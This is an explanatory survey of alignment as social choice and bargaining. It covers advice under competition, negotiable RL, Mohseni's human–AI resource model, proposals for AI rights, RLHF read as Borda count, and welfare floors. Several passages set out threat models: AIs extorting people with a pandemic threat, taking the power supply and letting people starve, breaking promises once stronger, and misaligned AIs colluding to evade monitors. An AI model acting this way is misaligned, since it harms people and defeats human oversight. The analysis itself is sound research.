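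Fudenberg and Liang's hospital accepts any report that fits its records and acts on it correctly. It doesn't need to spot a liar, because the protection comes from deciding beforehand what the AI may see. Song and colleagues' driver can be even more fallible and doesn't need to know anything about how the app works, but the app's designer needs to know which mistakes drivers make in order to choose the right shortlist.

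### Advice for many people at once

A shortlist that suits most people can leave others worse off than if they had no help. Song and colleagues describe a population in which 99% of people have one set of preferences and 1% have completely different ones. The algorithm with the highest total utility caters to the 99%. Song and colleagues suggest occasionally adding an option that the minority likes. The minority will usually spot it and most others will ignore it, so a little randomness can help the minority while making everyone else only slightly worse off.

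They also used about 5,000 people's rankings of sushi to design a menu with three of the five kinds. For most levels of accuracy, the menu with the highest total utility helped considerably fewer people than one based on the most common ranking. In a separate simulation, requiring the algorithm to benefit every type of person lowered average utility by at most 0.035, from 0.989 to 0.954. These comparisons assume that everyone gets the same utility from their first choice, the same from their second, and so on, which avoids the problem of comparing one person's gains with another's.

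Fudenberg and Liang's advice also puts all the risk of a hostile AI on the patients in the rare groups. The hospital's average score doesn't show this, since it counts every patient equally.

*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the competition result to many users with different preferences. If each AI can treat each user differently, every user does about as well as they would with a perfectly aligned AI that knows only what all the AIs know. This requires each AI's utility to be a sum of separate parts, one for each user's action, and each user's utility to be close to a non-negative combination of the parts that concern them.

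The guarantee can fail if each AI must give everyone the same information. Suppose the first AI gains 1 if Ana makes a well-informed choice and 2 if Ben does nothing because he lacks information. The second AI has the same preferences with Ana and Ben swapped. Each AI gets 2 if both stay silent but only 1 if either informs everyone, so both stay silent and neither user learns anything. With personalised advice, the first AI would inform Ana and the second would inform Ben.

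Under a stricter condition, the guarantee also holds for uniform advice. Each AI's utility must itself be close to a non-negative combination of the users' utilities, and the AIs must be able to reveal everything they know. But adding a single user can break the guarantee. In one example, an AI tells its only user the truth, and that user's utility is 1. When a second user arrives whom the AI wants to keep uninformed, the AI stops telling either user the truth, and the first user's utility falls to 2/3. With personalised advice, adding a user doesn't break the guarantee.

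In both versions, each user's utility depends only on their own action, so people whose choices harm others may become more effective at harming them. Markets have a similar weakness when AIs act instead of advising. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) finds that prices restrain misaligned AIs less when the AIs' actions put the whole economy at risk.

A town choosing a health project makes one decision for everybody, so personalised advice can't give each district its own outcome. A council could count as a single user in the original competition model, and rival AIs might then give it excellent advice. But the advice would serve the council's utility function, which may differ from the town's. If the council cared only about the north, it would learn everything it needed about all three projects and still build the hospital wing.

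## What do people get if they must bargain with an AI?

An AI that serves several parties has to follow one policy, even if they disagree about facts as well as about what they want. The parties might be two nations deploying a powerful AI together, or a couple with a domestic robot. Harsanyi's theorem assumes that the parties agree on the probabilities. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) works out what changes when they don't.

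In Critch's example, a robot divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets a utility of 30 from the whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90% sure the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure it will look green. They still disagree even though each knows what the other believes.

Suppose the robot will give Alice the whole cake if it looks red and Bob the whole cake if it looks green. Each is 90% sure of getting the cake and so expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, which makes both prefer this policy to sharing, where each gets 20. A robot that maximised the sum of their utilities with fixed, equal weights would always split the cake, because 20 + 20 is more than 30. With any other fixed weights, at least one of them would still expect less than 27.

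### Weights that follow the better predictor

A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy gives one party a higher expected utility without giving the other a lower one, where each party judges by their own beliefs. Critch proves that after the machine observes *o*, such a policy must maximise

*w*₁ × *P*₁(*o*) × *E*₁ + *w*₂ × *P*₂(*o*) × *E*₂.

Here *w*₁ is the first party's starting weight, *P*₁(*o*) is the probability that party gave to *o*, and *E*₁ is the utility they would expect from the machine's next steps after seeing *o*. The machine must therefore multiply each party's weight by the probability they gave to what happened, which moves weight towards the party that predicted better.

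Suppose two parties start with equal weights, and one gives an event a probability of 0.9 while the other gives it 0.5. If the event happens, the weights become 0.45 and 0.25, or about 64% and 36% when rescaled to add up to one. If it doesn't happen, they become about 17% and 83%. By its own probabilities, each party expects to end up with about 60% of the weight, so the arrangement works like a bet that both are glad to make. If they had agreed on the probabilities, the weights would have stayed equal, and the machine would have maximised Harsanyi's sum with fixed weights.

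Such a policy can still be bad for the group. Whatever colour the cake is, one person gets 30 and the other gets nothing, whereas sharing would give them 40 in total. So if their utilities are weighted equally, the policy that Alice and Bob both prefer has a lower aggregate utility than sharing, whichever single set of probabilities is used to evaluate both.

An AI that predicts better than people do would tend to gain weight under such an agreement. If the AI gave a probability of 0.9 to each of ten events, people gave each 0.5, and all ten happened, the AI would end up with 99.7% of the weight. Critch assumes, however, that the parties have already learned all they want to from each other's beliefs. People who knew that the AI was a better forecaster would do well to adopt its forecasts before agreeing to anything. The weights would then stay where they were.

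The theorem also doesn't determine the starting weights. Even a machine that serves one party and ignores the other is Pareto optimal, though the other party would be unlikely to agree to it. Each party will want at least as much as it could get without a deal, and Critch notes that the parties may exaggerate how much that is.

### Better than no deal, worse than before

The Nash product, which appeared earlier as a rule for combining people's preferences, comes from a theory of bargaining. The theory predicts that two parties will choose the agreement that maximises the product of their gains over the disagreement point.

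Suppose the town and the AI that runs its ambulances can share benefits worth 10 if they cooperate. If they stop, the town gets 2 and the AI gets 4. If the town gets *t* from a deal, the product of the gains is

(*t* − 2) × (10 − *t* − 4),

which is highest when *t* is 4, so each party gains 2. If the AI could arrange for the town to get 0 without a deal, the town's share would fall to 3, even though the AI never had to carry out the threat. In a more general version, the parties' gains have exponents that represent bargaining power, such as patience or speed. With the original disagreement point and three quarters of the bargaining power, the AI would also leave the town with 3.

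Suppose the town was getting 5 before the AI arrived, but has since closed its own ambulance service. It will accept a deal worth 4 because it would get only 2 without one. The deal is voluntary and wastes nothing, but the town is worse off than if the AI had never arrived.

### A model of people and AI sharing resources

Mohseni asks when a bargain would leave people better off than they were before AI. In the model, people and an AI divide one unit of resources, and five quantities determine what each can get.

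| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *x* | People's share of the resources |
| *s* | How productive resources are in people's hands (1 before AI) |
| *κ* | The AI's capability, or how much of its goal it achieves per unit of resources |
| *θ* | The AI's independence, or the fraction of its productivity that it keeps without people's help |
| *α* | The AI's alignment, or the weight it gives to people's payoff |

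People's payoff is 1 − e^(−*sx*), where *x* is their share of the resources and *s* is how productive those resources are in their hands. The payoff rises with their share, but with diminishing returns. Before AI, people had all the resources and *s* was 1, so their baseline payoff is 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. If AI makes resources ten times as productive in people's hands, they need only a tenth of the resources to match that baseline. The share they need is written *x*ₕ.

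The AI is fully productive only if people get at least a share *m*, because that share sustains the labour, institutions and infrastructure the AI relies on. The AI's utility is (1 − *α*) times its own output plus *α* times people's payoff.

Suppose first that the AI doesn't care about people, so *α* is 0. Without them, it can use all the resources and produce *θκ*. If it leaves them a share *x* that is at least *m*, it produces *κ*(1 − *x*), which is better for it only if *x* is less than 1 − *θ*. People are better off than before AI only if *x* is more than *x*ₕ. A share that benefits both therefore exists if and only if

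*θ* < 1 − max(*m*, *x*ₕ).

For example, let *s* be 10 and *m* be 5%, so that people need 10% of the resources. An AI that is 80% independent would give up as much as 20% to keep people's help, so any share between 10% and 20% benefits both. An AI that is 95% independent would give up at most 5%, which is less than people need. The AI's capability makes no difference here, because it multiplies what the AI produces by the same factor with or without people's help. Mohseni assumes, however, that more capable AIs will also be more independent.

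Even when some share would benefit both sides, people may not get it. If the AI is 80% independent but has nearly all the bargaining power, it will give people just enough to keep them useful. A share of 5% gives them a payoff of 0.39, compared with 0.63 before AI. If they could get more than 0.39 by refusing to deal, the AI would have to match that. Mohseni tried 16,384 combinations of parameter values. A share good for both sides existed in 62% of them, but people ended up above their baseline without any alignment in only 37%. These percentages depend on the ranges Mohseni chose and aren't probabilities.

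People may also have leverage if they can damage the AI when bargaining fails. If they can destroy a fraction *γ* of what it could produce at full productivity, it may be willing to leave them a share of up to 1 − *θ* + *γ*. An AI that needed nothing from people would then give them a share to avoid a fight. But it would be better off if they didn't exist, and a fixed amount of damage matters less to it as its output grows.

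### How much would the AI have to care?

Suppose the AI is fully independent and people can't impose any costs on it. Leaving them the share *x*ₕ costs the AI *κx*ₕ of its own output, to which it gives a weight of 1 − *α*. It gains people's baseline payoff, *b* ≈ 0.63, to which it gives a weight of *α*. The exchange is worthwhile for the AI only if

*α* > *κx*ₕ / (*κx*ₕ + *b*).

Mohseni proves that people can't be better off than before AI unless *α* is at least this high, under any method of bargaining. Giving them more than *x*ₕ doesn't lower this minimum, because of diminishing returns. The table shows the minimum *α* when people's productivity stays at 10 and when it rises with the AI's capability.

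| AI's capability | Minimum alignment, productivity 10 | Minimum alignment, productivity equal to capability |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.61 |

At a capability of 1,000, the AI loses 100 units of output if it leaves people a tenth of the resources, so it must value each unit of people's payoff about 158 times as much as a unit of its own output. If people's productivity also rises to 1,000, they need only a thousandth of the resources, and the AI loses only one unit by leaving them that much. An AI with all the bargaining power would need to be somewhat more aligned, but the required alignment would still stay at 0.73 if productivity kept pace with capability.

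The exact figures mean little, because *α* depends on the units used to measure the two payoffs. If we counted the AI's output in tens, the 0.94 in the table would become 0.61. Mohseni therefore relies only on the trend towards 1, which holds for any fixed choice of units.

That trend depends on what Mohseni calls the premise of insatiable goals, which is that as the AI becomes more capable, an extra unit of resources becomes worth more to it relative to what that unit is worth to people at their baseline. This might be true of an AI that wanted to find as many prime numbers as possible, but not of one that only wanted to run a town's ambulances well. Among Mohseni's combinations in which the AI was strong in every respect, the median alignment required was 0.98 if the value of its goal grew with capability and 0.51 if it didn't.

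An AI's effective alignment is also lower if it cares about the wrong measure of people's welfare. At a capability of 100, an AI with an *α* of 0.95 would just clear the minimum. If only half of its measure responded to people's actual welfare, it would bargain like an AI with an *α* of 0.90 and fall below the minimum.

Alignment may also be hard to maintain if there are many AIs and those that keep more resources spread faster. Suppose aligned AIs leave 10% of their resources to people while misaligned ones leave nothing. If monitors catch 30% of the misaligned AIs and take half of their resources, the expected penalty is 15%, which is more than the 10% that aligned AIs give up, so misaligned AIs die out as long as they are rare. If the monitors catch only 15%, the penalty is 7.5% and misaligned AIs take over. Monitoring is less effective if the monitors are drawn from the same population,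 because misaligned AIs don't report one another. Even a 30% catch rate then becomes inadequate once more than a third of the AIs are misaligned.

### Would a superior AI still have a use for people?

Salib and Goldstein (2026) think people could remain valuable to AI for a long time. *AI Rights for Human Safety* illustrates this with Alice, a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour. She could do her own tax return in half an hour, whereas Betty, an accountant, takes an hour and charges $300. Alice still hires Betty, because doing the return herself would cost her $500 in lost work. Betty is worse at everything but has a comparative advantage in tax returns, meaning that she gives up less by doing them.

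An AI whose goal was to find prime numbers might pay people to look after its servers, even if it could do the job better, so that it could use its computing power to find primes. By this argument, making the AI more capable doesn't remove its reason to trade and may even strengthen it, since a more capable AI would miss out on more primes for each hour of computing it used on maintenance.

Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that this depends on which resource the AI is short of. An AI that is short of computer chips can gain by hiring people, since they don't need chips to live. But an AI that is short of energy, which people also need, might do better to take over the power supply and let them starve.

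Mohseni replies that comparative advantage shows only that people add something, so *θ* is less than 1. People must also add more than the AI could produce with the resources they use. If human work raises the AI's output by 2% of its full level but people need 10% of the resources, the AI would rather have the resources. Horses could still pull a plough after the tractor arrived, but the number of horses and mules in the United States fell steeply.

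This reply is convincing if people and the AI want the same resources, as they do in the model, which has only one kind. It is weaker if a shortage of chips limits the AI and people live on things the AI has plenty of. But making and running chips takes energy and land, so an AI that wanted ever more chips would probably compete with people for both.

Competition doesn't necessarily help people either. If several AIs want human help, they may bid people's share up to 1 − *θ*, but no higher. If several identical groups of people can supply what an AI needs, they will undercut one another until each gets only its disagreement payoff.

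People who control something the AI can't get elsewhere may do much better than everyone else. In one of Mohseni's examples, 5% of the population controls the AI's computing supply. This group stays above its baseline without any alignment until the AI is more than 90% independent. The rest need an alignment of 0.81 to stay above theirs when the AI is only half independent. The gap exists because Mohseni assumes that the rest have less bargaining power and lose more if talks fail. Without these assumptions, they would also need no alignment when the AI is half independent.

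### Could people live well on very little?

In *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024) and the discussion below it, Barnett argues that an AI that no longer needs people also has less reason to harm them. For comparison, hunter-gatherers hinder few people's goals today, although they might hinder more if they ran the world's major governments. Barnett expects people to secure something like "a comfortable retirement" in an economy that AI has made far richer.

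Mohseni agrees that with growth, it takes relatively little to satisfy people, but points out that an AI that doesn't care about them still has no reason to provide it. The AI might leave them alone. If it also took nothing they had, they would be no worse off than before AI, though mutual benefit would have ended. Whether it would leave them alone depends on whether it wants the land, energy and materials that people use. It could get these without attacking anyone, by outbidding people for them.

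A commenter on the essay worries that an AI that would profit from a pandemic could extort a large payment from people in return for not starting one. Both sides would prefer the payment to the pandemic, but another AI could make the same threat five minutes later. As the AIs grew stronger and people had less to offer, the terms would get worse, until a painless death was the best deal people could get.

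Barnett replied that AI would create so much wealth that extortion wouldn't leave people worse off than if AI had never existed, but admitted not fully defending this claim. The disagreement point is a problem for this reply, because a larger total doesn't ensure that everyone gets more. The town had 5 on its own but got only 4 out of the larger total of 10.

People may also care about more than consumption. If they value being able to correct the AI, and each correction sets back the AI's goal, the AI will accept correction only if it cares enough about them. Mohseni shows that some alignment is then necessary even if the AI's goal is easily satisfied. Someone who wants only a comfortable retirement could do without that alignment, but many people would object to a retirement they had no power to change.

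### Would legal rights for AIs keep the peace?

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. Under current law, the owner of a misaligned AI can switch it off or retrain it, which gives both the AI and people a reason to attack before the other does. They represent this conflict with the following payoffs.

| | AI attacks | AI doesn't attack |
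|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| People don't attack | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 each instead of the 3,000 they would get if neither attacked. A contract not to fight wouldn't solve this, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it. But courts can enforce small trades, such as computing time in return for a vaccine. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, each gains more than 5,000 after 1,667 trades, and peace becomes more valuable than a successful attack.

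Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting (counting later gains for less) and say that including it would generally just mean more trades. But with these payoffs, a small discount could remove the reason for peace. If each trade counts for 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000. They also recognise that mutual attack remains an equilibrium, since a side that expects an attack should strike first. They hope the law would help both sides settle on trade by signalling that people intend to cooperate.

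They cite evidence that trade reduces conflict between people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims historically traded have less religious violence today. In an experiment, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks were more likely to vote for peace. But neither case involved a party that could become a thousand times as capable as the other.

A deal can also avoid war without leaving people better off. In another example from Salib and Goldstein, a war would destroy 20% of all resources, and each side would have an even chance of winning the rest. Each side expects 40% from fighting, so both should accept any split that gives them more. But if the AI's chance of winning were 90%, it would expect 72% from a war and people would expect only 8%. Both sides should then accept any deal that leaves people with between 8% and 28%, even though people might have lost most of what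 they once owned.

Salib and Goldstein's proposal is for AIs of moderate power, which could gain from trade and have reason to fear a fight. They accept that neither would be true of a sufficiently powerful AI, and that rights could help a moderately powerful one become that strong. They would therefore make an AI's rights conditional on it not using its wealth to become more dangerous, and they oppose giving AIs rights to improve themselves, reproduce or keep secrets.

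Those conditions need an enforcer. Mohseni argues that if people have lost their leverage, the enforcer must be either another AI, whose own alignment then matters, or a constraint built into the AI, which is a form of alignment. The commenter who raised extortion argues that human laws work partly because most police officers, judges and soldiers want to follow accepted norms, and that a society of AIs that obeyed rules only when doing so benefited them couldn't rely on that.

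Barnett answers that institutions created many of those norms by rewarding cooperation, and could do the same for AIs. This seems plausible while people, or AIs that care about people, hold enough power to punish cheating, but much less plausible once they lose it. Legal rights could make things safer while people still have that power, but are unlikely to replace it.

### Promises from a party that is getting stronger

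An AI may also make promises today that it has no reason to keep once it is more powerful. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* gives this as one of its main reasons for expecting conflict, arguing that rapid jumps in AI capabilities would make it hard for either side to strike a credible bargain.

Suppose people get 6 and an AI gets 4 under their present agreement. Letting the AI develop further would raise the total to 20, but its stronger bargaining position would leave people with only 5. People would therefore do better to halt its development, even though both sides would gain if people got 8 and the AI got 12. The AI could promise people 8, but they would have no way to hold it to that promise. Mohseni proves that if the AI could bind itself in advance, people would never halt development when a later deal would be better for both.

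A moderately aligned AI can make this problem worse. In one of Mohseni's examples, people halted development even though this left both sides worse off in 65% of possible later situations when the AI didn't care about them at all, and in 86% when its alignment was 0.8. The more caring AI gave people a better deal at the start, so they had more to lose from letting it grow stronger. These harmful halts fell to 43% of situations at an alignment of 0.99, and to zero at 0.998.

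Mohseni concludes that people should set up ways of binding AI to future terms while they can still halt its development, since later they would negotiate from a weaker position. They should also track AI's capabilities and how much it still depends on human labour, chips and power, and preserve their ability to make it worse off. Penalties for misaligned AIs should at least match what those AIs gain by leaving people nothing, and the monitors should come from outside the population they monitor.

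Control of computing could provide some of this leverage, but the leverage would belong to whoever held the chips. That government or company could use it to get a good deal for everyone or only for itself. Mohseni therefore advises treating control of computing as a question of who benefits as well as of safety.

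## Can training bring an AI's ranking closer to humanity's?

People would need less leverage over an AI that already ranked outcomes much as they do. Developers try to build such an AI by training language models on human judgements, most often with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. Developers fit a reward model to these choices so it can score responses nobody has judged. They then train the language model to give high-scoring responses while keeping it close to its original behaviour.

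Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula. If *r*(*y*) and *r*(*z*) are the scores of responses *y* and *z*, the probability that an annotator prefers *y* is

1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*)))).

If two responses have equal scores, an annotator has a 50% chance of preferring either one. If one response leads by 1, the chance of preferring it is 73%. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that giving each response the same score for everybody treats disagreement between annotators as noise around a common opinion.

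### Losing the strength of preferences

Suppose 60% of people gain 1 from option A and the other 40% gain 10 from option B. The average utility per person is 0.6 for A and 4 for B. But when annotators compare the two, 60% pick A, so the reward model scores A about 0.4 higher.

Further training can turn that small lead into near certainty. In the standard set-up, training multiplies the odds of each response by e^(*β* × score). A weaker penalty for straying from the original model means a larger *β*. If the original model was equally likely to give either answer, the trained model gives A 60% of the time when *β* is 1 and 98% of the time when *β* is 10.

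Collecting more comparisons wouldn't help. If the 60% gained 10 from A and the 40% gained only 1 from B, annotators would make the same choices, although A would now have the higher sum. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that no method can always recover the average-utility ranking from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

They imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income Americans pay for college. Training the chatbot on its users' feedback would make it mention the grants less often. Most users would benefit slightly, but some poorer students might never learn how they could afford college.

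Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a ranking learned from pooled comparisons matches the ranking by average utility if people's departures from the average are random and follow the same pattern for every option. This condition might roughly hold when annotators judge which of two summaries is clearer, but not when one group has far more at stake.

### An accidental voting rule

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that standard training ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule, if there is enough data and the reward model can give each response any score. Here, a response's Borda count is the share of people who prefer it to another response, averaged over all the other responses.

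With two options, the Borda count gives the same winner as a majority vote. Suppose the annotators also see B2, a slightly clumsier version of B that everyone likes a little less.

| | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to B2 | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| B2 | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B now wins, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. The winner also has the higher sum, but only by coincidence, since adding a clumsy copy of A instead would have given A a count of 80% and B only 40%. If the 60% gained 10 from A while the 40% gained 1 from B, adding B2 would make B win even though A had both the majority and the higher sum.

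Near-copies are common because a language model often words the same answer in several ways. Halpern and colleagues describe a fix that gives less weight to responses with many close neighbours, though developers still have to decide what counts as close. Annotators can also gain by lying. In the table, A's supporters could make A win again by claiming to prefer B2 to B, which would cut B's count to 40% and raise B2's only to 50%.

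Many developers replace the votes on each pair with the majority's answer before they fit the reward model. This produces a different voting rule, the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many majority contests they win. A would beat both B and B2 under this rule, but the strength of people's preferences would still not affect the ranking.

Real reward models can't assign arbitrary scores to every response, because the same parameters produce all the scores. Halpern and colleagues explain a proof by Ge and colleagues that a reward model can therefore rank *y* below *z* even if every annotator prefers *y*, which violates the Pareto principle. This can happen because parameters that fit most of the other comparisons well can get that one backwards.

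Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that gives each response a range of scores, with a wider range when people disagree about the response. They tested it on a dataset in which some annotators had judged how helpful responses were and others how harmless. An ordinary reward model trained on all the data scored the harmful response above the safe one for 25.1% of "jailbreak" prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into giving dangerous help. When they instead ranked responses by the low end of the range, the best version of their model made this mistake for 13.4%. Its accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. A wide range is a useful warning that people disagree, but it doesn't show which side has more at stake.

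### How much can people lose?

Distortion is the worst-case ratio between the best achievable aggregate utility and the aggregate utility of the policy a method learns. Halpern and colleagues assume that each person's utility for any response lies between 0 and 1. If *W*(*π*) is the average utility that people get from policy *π*, and *π*\* is the best policy for them, the distortion of *π* is the largest possible value of

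*W*(*π*\*) / *W*(*π*),

where we consider every set of utilities that could have produced the observed comparisons. A distortion of 1 means that people lose nothing, and a distortion of 5 means that they might get only a fifth of what they could have had.

The distortion has a limit because people's mistakes carry some information about how much they care. The survey assumes that person *i*, whose utilities are *u*ᵢ(*y*) and *u*ᵢ(*z*), prefers *y* with probability

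1 / (1 + e^(−*η*(*u*ᵢ(*y*) − *u*ᵢ(*z*)))).

The number *η* measures how strongly differences in utility affect people's choices. People choose at random if it is 0, and choose the option with higher utility if it is very large, even when the difference is slight.

We can fit the earlier example to this scale by letting 60% of people gain 0.1 from A and 40% gain 1 from B. When *η* is 10, the people who prefer A pick it only 73% of the time, while those who prefer B almost always pick B. A then gets about 44% of the votes, so B wins. When *η* is above about 16, the people who prefer A pick it often enough for it to win, and the average gain is 0.06 instead of 0.4, a ratio of 6.7.

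Halpern and colleagues report the following bounds, which Gölz and colleagues proved. They are approximate and become accurate as *η* grows.

| Method | Worst-case distortion |
|---|---|
| Standard reward learning, with no penalty for straying | At least *η*, and at most a constant times *η*² |
| Nash learning from human feedback | At most *η*/2 |
| Any method that gets one comparison from each person | At least *η*/2 |

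The ratio comes close to *η*/2 in an example with two options. Let *η* be 20, and suppose 91% of people gain 0.01 from A while 9% gain 1 from B. People in the first group are nearly indifferent, so they pick A only 55% of the time, but there are enough of them to give A just over half of all votes. B is worth 9.9 times as much to people on average, so a method that picks A, the winner of the vote, has a ratio of almost 10.

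Nash learning from human feedback looks for a policy whose responses people would prefer at least half the time to those of any other policy, instead of scoring each response separately. (The name refers to the Nash equilibrium, not to the product of utilities.) In the earlier vote between a park, a library and a swimming pool, where the majority's preferences formed a cycle, it would choose each option a third of the time. This gives the best possible guarantee for such limited data. But if 60% of people reliably pick A over B, the method chooses A every time, however much the other 40% would gain from B.

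Asking annotators better questions could recover more of the missing information about their preferences. If each annotator makes only one comparison, a population that is indifferent between two responses looks the same as one evenly split between passionate supporters of each. Halpern and colleagues cite results showing that, under certain assumptions, two comparisons per person or a choice of the best of three can be enough to infer how preferences vary across the population. The time people take to answer may also indicate how strongly they feel.

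### Putting a limit on harm

Maximising total utility can leave some people badly off, even with perfect information about everyone's preferences. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) propose a way to maximise total utility while limiting how much any person or group can lose. Their method requires a separate estimate of each person's preferences, so annotators can't be anonymous.

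The method describes each option by a list of features, such as how long a patient has waited for a kidney and how many years of life a transplant would add. Person *i* has a list of weights on these features, *θ*ᵢ. For each decision between two options, let *α* be the first option's features minus the second's, and let *p* be the probability that the AI picks the first. The AI's "impact", *ψ*, is the average over all its decisions of

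(*p* − ½) × *α*.

Person *i*'s welfare is then *θ*ᵢ · *ψ*, measured against an AI that tosses a coin every time. The list *ψ* is no longer than the list of features, yet it contains everything needed to work out how the AI's decisions affect each person's welfare. If *w*ᵢ is person *i*'s weight in the sum and *b*ᵢ is the lowest welfare the designers will allow that person, the problem is to choose *ψ* so as to maximise

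*w*₁(*θ*₁ · *ψ*) + … + *w*ₙ(*θ*ₙ · *ψ*), subject to *θ*ᵢ · *ψ* ≥ *b*ᵢ for everyone.

This is a linear programme, a kind of problem that computers can solve efficiently.

Suppose the AI only ever decides between A and B from the first example. If it always picks B, each of the 40% gains 5 compared with a coin toss and each of the 60% loses 0.5, an average gain of 1.7. If nobody may lose more than 0.1, the AI can pick B at most 60% of the time, and the average gain falls to 0.34. If nobody may lose anything, it has to toss a coin.

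The limit causes a smaller loss when the AI makes many kinds of decision, because it applies to each person's average across all decisions. Suppose half of the AI's decisions concern something else, and everyone gains 2 from the same option in those decisions. The AI can then always pick that option in those decisions and B in the rest, and even A's supporters will do better on average than with coin tosses.

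A floor on someone's welfare in effect gives them just enough extra weight in the sum to keep them from falling below the floor. Designers can protect a group in the same way by using its members' average preferences, though some members may still lose.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also show that standard RLHF has the same average impact as picking a random annotator for each decision and following that person's choice, provided the training questions resemble the real ones. In the example, the AI would pick A 60% of the time, which is 0.34 worse on average than tossing a coin.

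Tests of the approach used existing data about four kinds of choice. The kidney data has five features and about 400 answers per person. In the food data, 19 people involved with 412 Food Rescue, a charity that distributes donated food, each answered 45 questions. The data on language models covers 2,387 annotators from several countries, and the trolley problems come from the Moral Machine.

The table shows how often a person's fitted preferences predicted choices that the researchers had held back. It also shows how much aggregate utility people would lose, compared with the best policy, if the AI followed a randomly chosen person each time. That rule gives nobody a reason to lie about their preferences, but in the worst case people could lose almost all the utility the best policy would give them.

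| | Choices predicted correctly | Loss from following a random person |
|---|---|---|
| Which patient gets a kidney | 87.8% | 15.7% |
| Who receives donated food | 79.5% | 31.0% |
| Which model response is better | 74.5% | 26.0% |
| Whom a self-driving car spares | 60.1% | 41.8% |

None of the losses came close to that worst case. People mostly agreed on which features should count in favour of a patient or a food recipient, but differed on how much each should count. They disagreed more fundamentally about trolley problems and model responses.

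For the model responses, maximising the plain sum, RLHF and following a random person each left some annotators worse off than coin tosses would have. Setting a floor on each annotator's welfare kept everyone at or above the chosen level, but average welfare dropped as the floor rose. A small number of annotators with unusual preferences accounted for most of this drop. A floor protects such people whatever they want, so it could also benefit someone who wanted others to suffer.

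The guarantees depend on accurate estimates of people's preferences. The estimates for the trolley problems predicted only 60.1% of choices, when guessing would get 50%, and were so overconfident that they did worse than guessing by a standard measure of error. A floor based on them might protect people from the wrong things. The assumption that utility is a weighted sum of features seems less of a problem. A more flexible formula predicted the kidney choices slightly better, but using the weighted sum there would have lost only 1.1% of the achievable welfare.

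The method may also compare people unfairly. The Bradley–Terry formula assigns stronger preferences to people who choose more consistently, so they count for more than hesitant people, even those with more to lose. In the kidney and trolley data, people judged what should happen to others, so "harm" there means that the AI goes against someone's opinion, not that the person misses out on a transplant.

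### Training on a simulated citizens' assembly

Mazeika and colleagues tried to change a model's utilities directly, after finding that GPT-4o's answers implied it valued some people's lives more than others'. They simulated a citizens' assembly, in which a representative group of people discusses a difficult question and reaches a decision. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, played the citizens.

The study used 12,746 questions, each a choice between two of 373 outcomes. Each question had six citizen profiles, drawn from US census data with details such as age, occupation, income and state, and assigned at random to the Democrats or the Republicans. Llama answered the question as each of the six citizens. If four of them chose the first outcome, the training target was a 67% chance of choosing it.

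They trained a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, to match these targets on 80% of the questions, while keeping its internal activity on ordinary text close to the original. On the remaining questions, the model's agreement with the simulated majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. Its political bias also visibly decreased. When it answered open questions, it named the option with the highest fitted utility 30.0% of the time, down from 36.6% before training, so the new preferences still had some influence outside forced choices.

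This is good evidence that training can move a model's stated preferences towards a chosen target, at least for new pairings of familiar outcomes. It is much weaker evidence that the model moved towards the public's preferences. Llama produced the simulated citizens' answers by predicting what someone with a given profile would typically say, and those predictions could be wrong. The researchers also instructed Llama not to make Democrats far left or Republicans moderate, which built their own assumptions into the answers. Researchers could check the simulated answers by asking real people with matching profiles the same questions.

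The simulation also left out the discussion. Members of a real assembly hear evidence and may change their minds, whereas these simulated citizens voted separately. Six votes is also a very small sample. If 60% of the simulated population preferred an outcome, six randomly chosen voters would give it a majority only 54% of the time, tie 28% of the time and favour the other outcome 18% of the time. Averaging over thousands of questions would reduce some of this noise, but vote shares would still not measure how strongly anyone felt.

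### Whose values do developers write down?

Developers also publish documents that describe the behaviour they aim for. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

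OpenAI's Model Spec gives different people different kinds of authority rather than adding up their utilities. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the document and sets the boundaries. Companies that build products on its models give instructions within those boundaries, and users direct the work within the limits set by both. A "chain of command" determines which instruction applies when instructions conflict.

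People affected by a decision who aren't using the model have no place in that chain. The Spec protects them indirectly, by asking models to consider the foreseeable consequences of their actions and the circumstances of those affected. If the town's council used such a model to choose a health project, the council would give the instructions, and the southern district would depend on the model to consider people outside the conversation.

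This partly resembles the proposal by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues that AI systems should follow standards suited to their roles. But they wanted the people affected to negotiate those standards, whereas OpenAI writes the Spec itself. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says a core reason for the document is the company's belief in AI that more people can "access, understand, and help shape". Publishing the Spec makes it easier for outsiders to object, though OpenAI still decides what to change.

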